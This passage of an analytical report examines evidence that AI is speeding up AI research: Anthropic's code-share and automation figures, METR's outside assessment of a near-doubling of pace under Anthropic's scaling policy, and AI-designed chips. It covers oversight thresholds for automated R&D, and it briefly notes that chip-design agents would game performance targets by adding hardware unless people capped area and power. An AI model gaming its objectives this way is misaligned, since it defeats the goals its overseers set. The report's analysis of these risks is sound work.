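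How much these shortages matter depends on which skills the loop needs. A lack of data about surgery would hold back broad capability without slowing an AI that improves training algorithms. Reed makes the stronger claim that AI research itself depends on skills that are hard to record and check, and agents' poor judgement on open research questions gives this some support. But even he predicts only a delay, with the need for data stretching a rapid acceleration out by several years. If Davidson's replies hold, the delay would be shorter. In the growth models, waiting for data lengthens the delay in the loop without weakening the loop itself.

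## Measurements inside companies

Company records cover much of what the experiments leave out, including full-size training runs, long projects and the time people spend waiting for each other. But a company can't observe the same year both with and without AI, so every claim about AI's contribution rests on a comparison with something else, usually an earlier year or an employee's guess. Most of the figures also come from companies that sell the AI they are measuring.

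### Who writes the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Google has put its own share of AI-written code at 75%.

These percentages depend on what a company counts. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure covers only lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and because other programs, rather than people, generated some of the remaining lines.

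Code merged per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the new total, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. People who delegate most of their coding are unlikely to type more than they used to, so Claude's true share is probably 90% or higher.

Some of this code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which customers' software uses the model) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of engineering, because it probably wouldn't have paid someone to spend that long on the problem.

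Code quality is harder to measure than the number of lines written. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026. Automated tests are not enough to judge quality. METR found that open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

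Merged code has at least passed review, but an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic. The company tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and found that it would have caught about a third of them. That is a real improvement, because very good engineers had missed these bugs, but a test on known bugs doesn't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

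### After the code is written

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Suppose engineers used to spend one hour of an eight-hour day reading their colleagues' changes. If everyone writes eight times as much code, reading it with the same care takes the whole day. The engineers then have to read less carefully, leave more of the reading to Claude, or merge changes more slowly.

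The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar loss between writing code and shipping software. According to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, 2.8 times the activity produced 1.3 times the releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. The extra activity may have made some releases larger or better, which a count of releases would miss, but better software should also have attracted more downloads.

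An AI laboratory may lose less of the gain at these later steps, because code for an experiment has no customers, and the researcher can delete it the next day. The experiment still needs chips to run on, and someone has to interpret the results. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, which suggests that choosing among them has also become a bottleneck.

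### Work that Claude leads

Unlike counts of lines of code, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the company's AI R&D Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised Claude in that 26%. Anthropic also disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is still striking, but it doesn't show that projects finish much faster. If the index measured shares of project time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, projects would finish 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from the other 74%, where people lead and Claude helps.

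In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards that goal.

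The intern needs a lot of help. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. This counts only successes, so the share of all attempts that agents finish alone must be lower. If 60% of attempts succeeded, fewer than 30% would succeed without help. These tasks are also much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition. The claim can still be accurate because the definition allows for human direction, but it describes agents doing delegated work more than working independently.

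Naam, who considers the loop far too weak to sustain itself, reads OpenAI's data on its real research tasks as flat, while Anthropic's index rises steeply. The two companies could both be right, because they measure different things. If people give an agent ten times as many projects and it needs help on the same fraction of them, it leads far more of the company's work without becoming more reliable.

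Anthropic has some evidence that Claude has become more reliable. In May 2026, Claude completed 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions without needing correction, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days. However, a Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, and employees chose which tasks to give Claude. They may have learned to avoid tasks on which Claude fails, though they may also have begun giving it more ambitious ones.

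Anthropic's evidence on research judgement is more mixed than the headline figure suggests. In sessions where the researcher was about to take a detour, Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's next step 64% of the time. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. At face value, these figures imply that the model would win more often than not only if at least two thirds of a researcher's decisions were detours. A model with this record is useful as a second opinion for someone who is stuck, but the company would do worse if it always followed the model's suggestions.

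### METR's objections to the first risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when more capable models need stronger safeguards. In the February 2026 report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. Its evidence included a survey of how employees used Opus 4.6.

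METR reviewed this argument in May and found the evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had found in earlier research, including its trial of open-source developers, that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR also objected to the structure of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tested for full autonomy, meaning whether a model could automate R&D completely, but had neglected acceleration. AI could speed up research substantially long before it could automate all of it, and the speed itself could be dangerous.

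METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations had found Opus 4.6 incapable of R&D in key areas. It also cited the lack of public reports of the model automating any such area, which is a weaker reason because a company might not publicise such automation. The review provides little evidence about later models, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind many of the gains described above.

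### Anthropic's estimates through the summer

By August, Anthropic was measuring acceleration directly. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI R&D. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings what would take two at the baseline rate.

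For the second route, the baseline must reflect both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has sustained without such help. Automation, as opposed to extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

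Anthropic reported in August that its leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued into 2026.

METR saw an unredacted version and calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't. A factor of 1.97 is below two, but no estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish them.

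The system cards that Anthropic publishes with each new model gave outsiders less information. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers, and described the model's ability to accelerate internal R&D as "in line with current trends". That phrase offers limited reassurance, because the trend itself could be getting steeper. Three weeks later, in the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi.

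### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access that no earlier outside group had. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of how much more efficient training had become. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration helped METR throughout.

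METR concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. It based this judgement on all the evidence, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreement about it within METR's team.

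On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's models have improved an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes a constant pace. The estimate is close to the factor of two in Anthropic's policy, but the interval includes values on both sides of two, so the true figure could be above or below it.

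### How the index produces a factor of 1.9

hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains how Anthropic builds its index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical method called item response theory estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, in the way that an exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers. A model can therefore get a score without taking every test. Few benchmarks connect the internal and public data, so scores on Anthropic's index aren't directly comparable with public ones.

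To detect acceleration, the analyst plots scores against time and fits two straight lines with different slopes. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio of the slopes is 1.9.

A single jump could produce the same ratio. If the underlying pace stayed at 10 points a year but one unusually good model added a one-time 9 points, the index would rise by 19 points that year and 10 the next. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could explain the ratio this way, with Mythos Preview as the jump. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because scores kept climbing quickly after Mythos Preview.

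METR had data on three such models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in its card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the new models. This addresses the concern about a single jump fairly well, though a few more months of fast progress would be stronger evidence.

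The ratio also depends on the growth rate in the earlier period. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. If the normal rate was 12 points a year rather than 10, then 19 points in a year is an acceleration by a factor of about 1.6.

The index's limited coverage is a larger source of uncertainty. Benchmarks need tasks with checkable answers, so the AECI measures the kind of work that the agents in the experiments did well. It provides little evidence about the open research questions on which they failed. METR lists this focus as a reason it may be overestimating the acceleration, in a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR adds that the true figure could also be higher, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI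 growth had sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. On an index of this kind, multiplying compute by a fixed amount adds roughly a fixed number of points, so compute that triples every year produces a straight line. For compute to make the line steeper, it would have to grow by a larger factor each year than before, and METR found no such change.

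That still leaves several other explanations, such as more staff, better data or a new training method. The public index shows that these can have large effects. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on it began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, when developers were turning to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before they answer. This is almost exactly the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, and it began ten months before Claude Code came out. A near-doubling of pace is therefore not enough to show that AI has started to build AI.

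METR estimates that AI use accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since, which fits what Anthropic reported in August.

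The 80% estimate matters more for recursive self-improvement than the 1.9, but there is less public evidence for it. Anyone can check the reasoning behind a slope on a chart, but METR based the 80% on records that Anthropic didn't allow it to publish. METR's researchers do not seem to have been seeking this result. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside Anthropic, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

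Staff told METR that AI has so far contributed mainly as an assistant, with fully autonomous contributions playing a smaller role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic may therefore have doubled its pace without meeting its own definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires full autonomy.

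The doubling also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic kept adding chips and staff. The growth model's test is whether each index point raises research productivity by about 15% when those inputs stay fixed. METR saw no convincing evidence of a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times with new information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

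### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Mythos 5 had estimated about half that. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

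The estimates can be misleading even if they are honest and careful. For example, a researcher might spend 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours designing experiments. If AI then lets her code 23 times as fast but doesn't help with design, she might still divide her week equally between the two.

| | Coding | Design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her old week, by hand | 20 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
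| The same work, with AI | 0.9 hours | 20 hours | 20.9 hours |
| Her new week's output, if done by hand | 460 hours | 20 hours | 480 hours |

An engineer who now produces in 40 hours what would take her 480 hours by hand can truthfully report being 12 times as productive. But on the work she did before, she is only 1.9 times as fast. The first figure values new code as highly as the old, though she would never have written most of it by hand, while the second excludes the value of anything new. Her real gain lies between the two, and a quick question on Slack doesn't specify which figure she should report.

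In its March poll of 130 research employees, Anthropic tried to avoid this by asking about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents had probably not thought the question through.

Even if AI makes employees twelve times as productive, their company may work only twice as fast. Suppose that AI speeds up the steps that take up 55% of a project's time by a factor of 12, while the other 45%, mostly waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The project then finishes 2.0 times as fast. With a sixfold speedup of the same steps, it would finish 1.8 times as fast. So between Mythos 5 and the newest model, employees' estimate of their productivity gain could double while the company's pace rose by less than a tenth.

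This also means the polls can't confirm METR's result. The interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling of the pace, as METR says, but with different assumptions about waiting time they would also be consistent with a factor of 1.3 or 3.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones relied on hidden material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

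Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to accelerate too. Both reasons are plausible and both favor redaction, so an outsider can't easily tell how much each one counted. Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

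METR is funded by donations and accepts no fee for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Access to the records would let other experts test the 80% attribution, but probably wouldn't end the argument.

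### Crossing the threshold

Four days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged in the system card that the model had not met the acceleration threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned public offering, Anthropic announced that the threshold had been met. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

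In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz rejects the judgement about the released model. METR's factor of 1.9 refers to Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, but he considers the two reasonably close in capability. Zinner thinks the documents are compatible, because the card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company. They are logically compatible, but pace describes a company rather than a model, so a test applied to each release separately could keep coming out negative while the company's progress doubled.

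A threshold that can be met by expectation makes sense because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them. A team has to finish, train and test a model before its score appears. In its filings, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred.

But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a measurement. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. McCandlish promised on 5 November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, including where it stands against the policy.

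## Case reports from chip design and manufacture

The gains METR measured at Anthropic came from software running on existing chips. For recursive self-improvement to reach hardware, AI also has to help produce better chips, or more of them.

### From specification to data centre

| Step | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects decide what the chip must do, how fast, and with how much power and area | Judgement, on a computer |
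| Logic design | Engineers describe the circuits in a hardware language such as Verilog | Software |
| Verification | Engineers simulate the circuits and compare their behaviour with the specification | Software |
| Layout | Tools turn the description into logic gates, position them and draw the wires | Software |
| Tape-out | The team sends the finished layout file to the factory | Handover |
| Fabrication | The factory builds the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer | Physical |
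| Packaging | Machines cut up the wafers, mount the chips and connect them to memory | Physical |
| Testing | Machines run each chip and reject the faulty ones | Physical |
| Use | Technicians install the chips in a data centre, and programs run on them | Physical, then software |

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, estimate that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market takes hundreds of engineers, 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million. Elsewhere they give the same time range for the work up to tape-out alone, so the estimate is rough. They work for Verkor, a start-up that wants to automate chip design, which gives them a reason to stress how slow the process is now.

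Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending, according to the same paper. Engineers can't patch the wiring in a finished chip as they can software, and a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

As a rule of thumb, fabrication of an advanced chip then takes three to five months, and packaging and testing take several weeks more.

### AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve has contributed to both the software and the hardware side of this sequence. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

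1. It picks an earlier version from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes edits. The 2025 system used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of quick ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with small, easy tests so that bad versions fail cheaply.
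4. Promising versions go into the database, where they can inspire later ones.

AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch, Google's previous system, could change only 10 to 20. An AlphaEvolve search needs thousands of proposals rather than the millions FunSearch needed, and each evaluation can use around 100 hours of computing.

People still decide what counts as an improvement. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a programmer writing the instructions, the first version of the encryption software and the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tasks requiring manual experiments are out of scope for AlphaEvolve.

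One of Google's own uses of AlphaEvolve was to improve Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. Suppose a machine has 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. Two jobs that each need 4 cores and 32 GB fill the memory and leave 8 cores idle. If Borg instead pairs one of them with a job that needs 12 cores and 32 GB, it uses the whole machine. VentureBeat calls such idle cores "stranded resources". *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve used a simulator, which Google had built from records of past workloads, to look for a better rule for choosing machines. Google then used the winning rule across all its data centres.

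AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a low-level program that runs one kind of calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into smaller blocks, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks. Such multiplication makes up much of the work in training a model. The table gives the results from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

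| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
| Matrix kernel used to train Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's own AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed; no figure for power, area or speed |

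### A closed loop with a small gain

The Gemini result completes a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and made Gemini's training faster. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performs better with a better underlying model. So AlphaEvolve should find better kernels with a better Gemini, which would make the next Gemini cheaper to train.

Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* quotes Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science, as saying that AlphaEvolve "has had substantial impact". At Google's scale, 0.7% of all computing is worth a lot of money, but these gains add little to AI progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving in training time equals about three days of progress. If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a 0.7% gain in usable computing equals about two days of growth.

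As in the 100-day project, the unchanged parts limit the gain. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 23% more work per second, its running time fell by about 19%. Since total training time fell by only 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by only about 0.6%, so the next round of improvement would be smaller than the first. This calculation leaves out the engineers' time saved, which may matter more than the 1% efficiency gain. Google DeepMind reports that optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

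In the year after announcing AlphaEvolve, Google made it a regular tool for designing its next generation of TPUs. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system took two days to find better rules for deciding which data a cache (a small, fast memory) should discard. Similar work had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a counterintuitive circuit that went directly into the silicon of the next TPUs. The update doesn't report how much faster or more efficient the circuit makes them.

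Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models of the type used for language. This gain was probably larger than Gemini's 1% because Google's engineers had already spent years tuning their own training code, which left less waste to remove. Google chose which results to publish, so the typical gain is likely smaller than the published ones.

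### The dispute over AlphaChip

In 2021, Google's researchers made a bolder claim about layout, reporting in *Nature* that their method, later named AlphaChip, took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers on all key measures. Engineers have to position a chip's large blocks, called macros, such as memory arrays, so that the wires stay short but the blocks aren't crowded together.

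AlphaChip learns by trial and error. It divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time. Another program then positions the smaller circuits and scores the layout on wire length, density and congestion. The lower the score, the higher AlphaChip's reward. Since the reward comes only at the end, it is hard to learn which placements helped, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method for needing many attempts.

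Google has used AlphaChip for parts of three generations of TPUs. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip handled more of the layout with each generation and produced shorter wires than the company's engineers did.

The main challenge concerns simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. It doesn't learn from one chip to the next. A 2022 study at Google claimed that well-implemented annealing beat the *Nature* method, and outside researchers who tried to replicate the *Nature* work were also critical.

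*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), the reply from AlphaChip's developers, raised five objections to the outside replication. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues list these objections in the revised version of their 2023 paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, and describe new experiments to address them.

| Objection to the replication | Response |
|---|---|
| It had no peer review | It was a conference paper, and a later peer-reviewed analysis cross-checked it |
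| It skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other designs | The team used Google's pre-trained model and also pre-trained its own |
| Training may have ended too early | The team doubled the training, and repeated it up to twice on larger designs if it failed |
| The test chips used outdated technology | The team added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process |
| It used too little computing | The team ran 256 data-collection jobs instead of 26; Google had used 512 |

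Annealing and human experts still outperformed the latest AlphaChip, with far less computing. The objections about pre-training and computing were reasonable, and Cheng and colleagues seem to have answered them well. They argue, citing Google's own documentation, that using half as many collection jobs as Google slows training but doesn't make the layouts worse.

However, their result applies only to the original method. They left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with a conventional placement program, because they wanted to test the claim in *Nature*. Google may get better results with its current tools. As of November 2025, Google had not released all of the data and code, so outsiders can't fully check the original comparison.

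Google's use of AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs shows that its layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than simulated annealing would have produced. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant comparison is with the best tool that doesn't use AI. If annealing would have produced equally good layouts, AlphaChip helped design the next generation of AI chips without improving them.

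### Processors designed by agents

AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip each improve one part of a design that people have already specified. In March 2026, Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had designed a whole processor in 12 hours. The agent received only a 219-word instruction document, manuals and standard software tools, including Spike, which simulates how a correct processor of this type should behave.

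The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the code for each part and tested the parts separately. It then ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared every result with Spike's. In one test, a program jumped to a new address, but the processor still carried out an instruction it had fetched before the jump. The agent traced the signals, found that the circuit for discarding such instructions was broken, and worked out a fix. Once the programs ran correctly, it produced full layouts of several versions and used the timing reports to make them faster.

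The result, VerCore, runs at 1.48 GHz in simulation, slightly below the 1.6 GHz specified in the document. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. VerCore's layout is 70 micrometres on each side, so more than 100,000 copies would fit on a large AI chip.

Nobody had manufactured VerCore when Kundu described it in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. Verkor had tested the processor only in simulation and laid it out with an academic design kit that models a 7-nanometre process. The company planned to show a version on a reprogrammable chip in July.

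The agent also needed more guidance than a 219-word document suggests. One line of the document limited average clock cycles per instruction to 1.5, and without it the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The agent also made mistakes typical of a programmer new to hardware, such as assuming that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a shorter path through the circuit. It corrected these mistakes after seeing measurements, but they wasted time. Krishna and colleagues believe that experienced architects will remain essential.

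They nevertheless predict that teams using such agents will tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months. The forecast comes from a start-up, and no team has yet reported meeting that schedule. The evidence for it includes a test in which the agent fixed problems in a larger, 13-stage processor, but fixing an existing design is easier than creating one.

Other agents have worked on processors under closer human direction. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested major changes such as running several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents wrote the code and tested it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. These tests measure the design on real hardware, but not on a chip manufactured from it.

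In November 2026, the start-up Architect Labs claimed that its agents had created a new type of processor, Frostbite. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that in pre-silicon tests it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an in-order core, a simple processor that runs instructions in sequence. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned it for. The lower figure is a better guide to performance on new programs, but both figures compare Frostbite with a simple core, which is easy to outperform.

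Agents have also improved individual parts of chips. *Agentic Architect* (2026) describes agents that evolve caches and branch predictors (circuits that guess which instruction will come next) in a simulator. People had to limit area and power because otherwise the agents could raise performance by adding more hardware. In *CktEvo* (2026), a language model rewrote existing chip code, cutting the delay of an audio circuit by 11% without changing its area. It reduced the area of a network circuit by only 0.6%, with no change in delay.

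| Design | What AI contributed | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Caches and branch predictors in *Agentic Architect* | Improved parts, within human limits | Simulation |
| Frostbite | The whole architecture, according to the start-up | Pre-silicon tests |
| VerCore | Everything after a short specification | Layout |
| Processors in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs* | Code and testing, under human direction | Reconfigurable chip |
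| AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit | One small part of a chip | The chip's own silicon |

So far, the AI changes to chip designs that have come closest to manufacture are the smallest ones. Timing may partly explain this, because a processor that an agent designed in 2026 could hardly have been manufactured and put into use by the end of that year.

Chip companies already use AI tools with less autonomy to design real products. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that Cadence and Synopsys, two of the largest makers of design software, announced in 2023 and 2024 that engineers had completed hundreds of designs with their AI-enhanced tools. Engineers on those projects still set the goals and decided what to try next. Synopsys now plans to go further with seven specialised agents. It aims to make them generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing (2026) in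 *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

### What remains after tape-out

Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and another 6 months to fabricate, package and test. If agents cut the design time to 4.5 months, the middle of Verkor's forecast, the total falls from 30 months to 10.5, a 2.9-fold speedup. The physical steps then take more than half of the total time, and the chip would still take 6 months even if the design work were instant.

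If the team finds an error only in the finished chip, fixing it can add another cycle. In this example, a full second cycle would raise the total from 10.5 months to 16.5, plus the time to find and fix the error. Some repairs change only the upper layers of wiring and take less time, but the factory still has to make new wafers.

Better verification can therefore save physical time as well as design time. If AI reduces the chance of needing a second cycle from 30% to 10%, it saves an average of 1.2 months. But a company that uses agents to rush through verification could lose time overall. If skipping a month of checks raises the chance of a second cycle by 20 percentage points, the company saves one month but loses an average of 1.2.

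Even when the design has no errors, some of the chips will not work. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that do. A simple textbook formula assumes that fatal defects fall randomly across the wafer:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

At 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the yield for a large chip of 8 square centimetres is 45%. Halving the defect density raises the yield to 67%, which gives 49% more working chips from the same wafers. Companies can sell some faulty chips with the damaged parts switched off, so actual gains may be smaller.

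Engineers can't calculate a chip's defect rate from the layout file because it depends on dust, small alignment errors, and variations between machines and materials. They have to make wafers, look for faults, change the process and make more. Inspection during fabrication reveals some problems within days, but others show up only when a finished chip runs. An AlphaEvolve search with 100 rounds would take 100 days if each round took a day, but 33 years if each round had to wait four months for finished wafers. Engineers can test many changes at once, which reduces the number of rounds, but they can't use the results of a round until its wafers are finished.

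Faster design also leads more teams to compete for the same factories. Verkor expects companies to design many chips that would previously have been too expensive to develop. If each tape-out costs $30 million, a company that turns ten ideas into layouts instead of one still needs $300 million to make them all. Agents could reduce this problem by predicting which designs aren't worth manufacturing, just as they could reduce the number of experiments needed in AI research.

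### The shortage of memory

AI processors need memory to hold the model and its data, and the most powerful AI chips carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the same package. SK Hynix, one of the few manufacturers of this memory, expects the shortage of memory chips to last through 2030. The company benefits when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, but it also knows more than most about how much new capacity is coming.

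Suppose each processor needs 8 memory stacks and manufacturers can supply 5.6 million stacks a year. That is enough for 700,000 processors, even if chip factories could make more. If AI then designs a processor that is twice as fast but needs 12 stacks, the supply is enough for only about 467,000, and total computing power rises by a third instead of doubling. It would double if the faster processor still needed only 8 stacks, so a long memory shortage makes designs and models that use less memory more valuable.

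### Existing chips and existing factories

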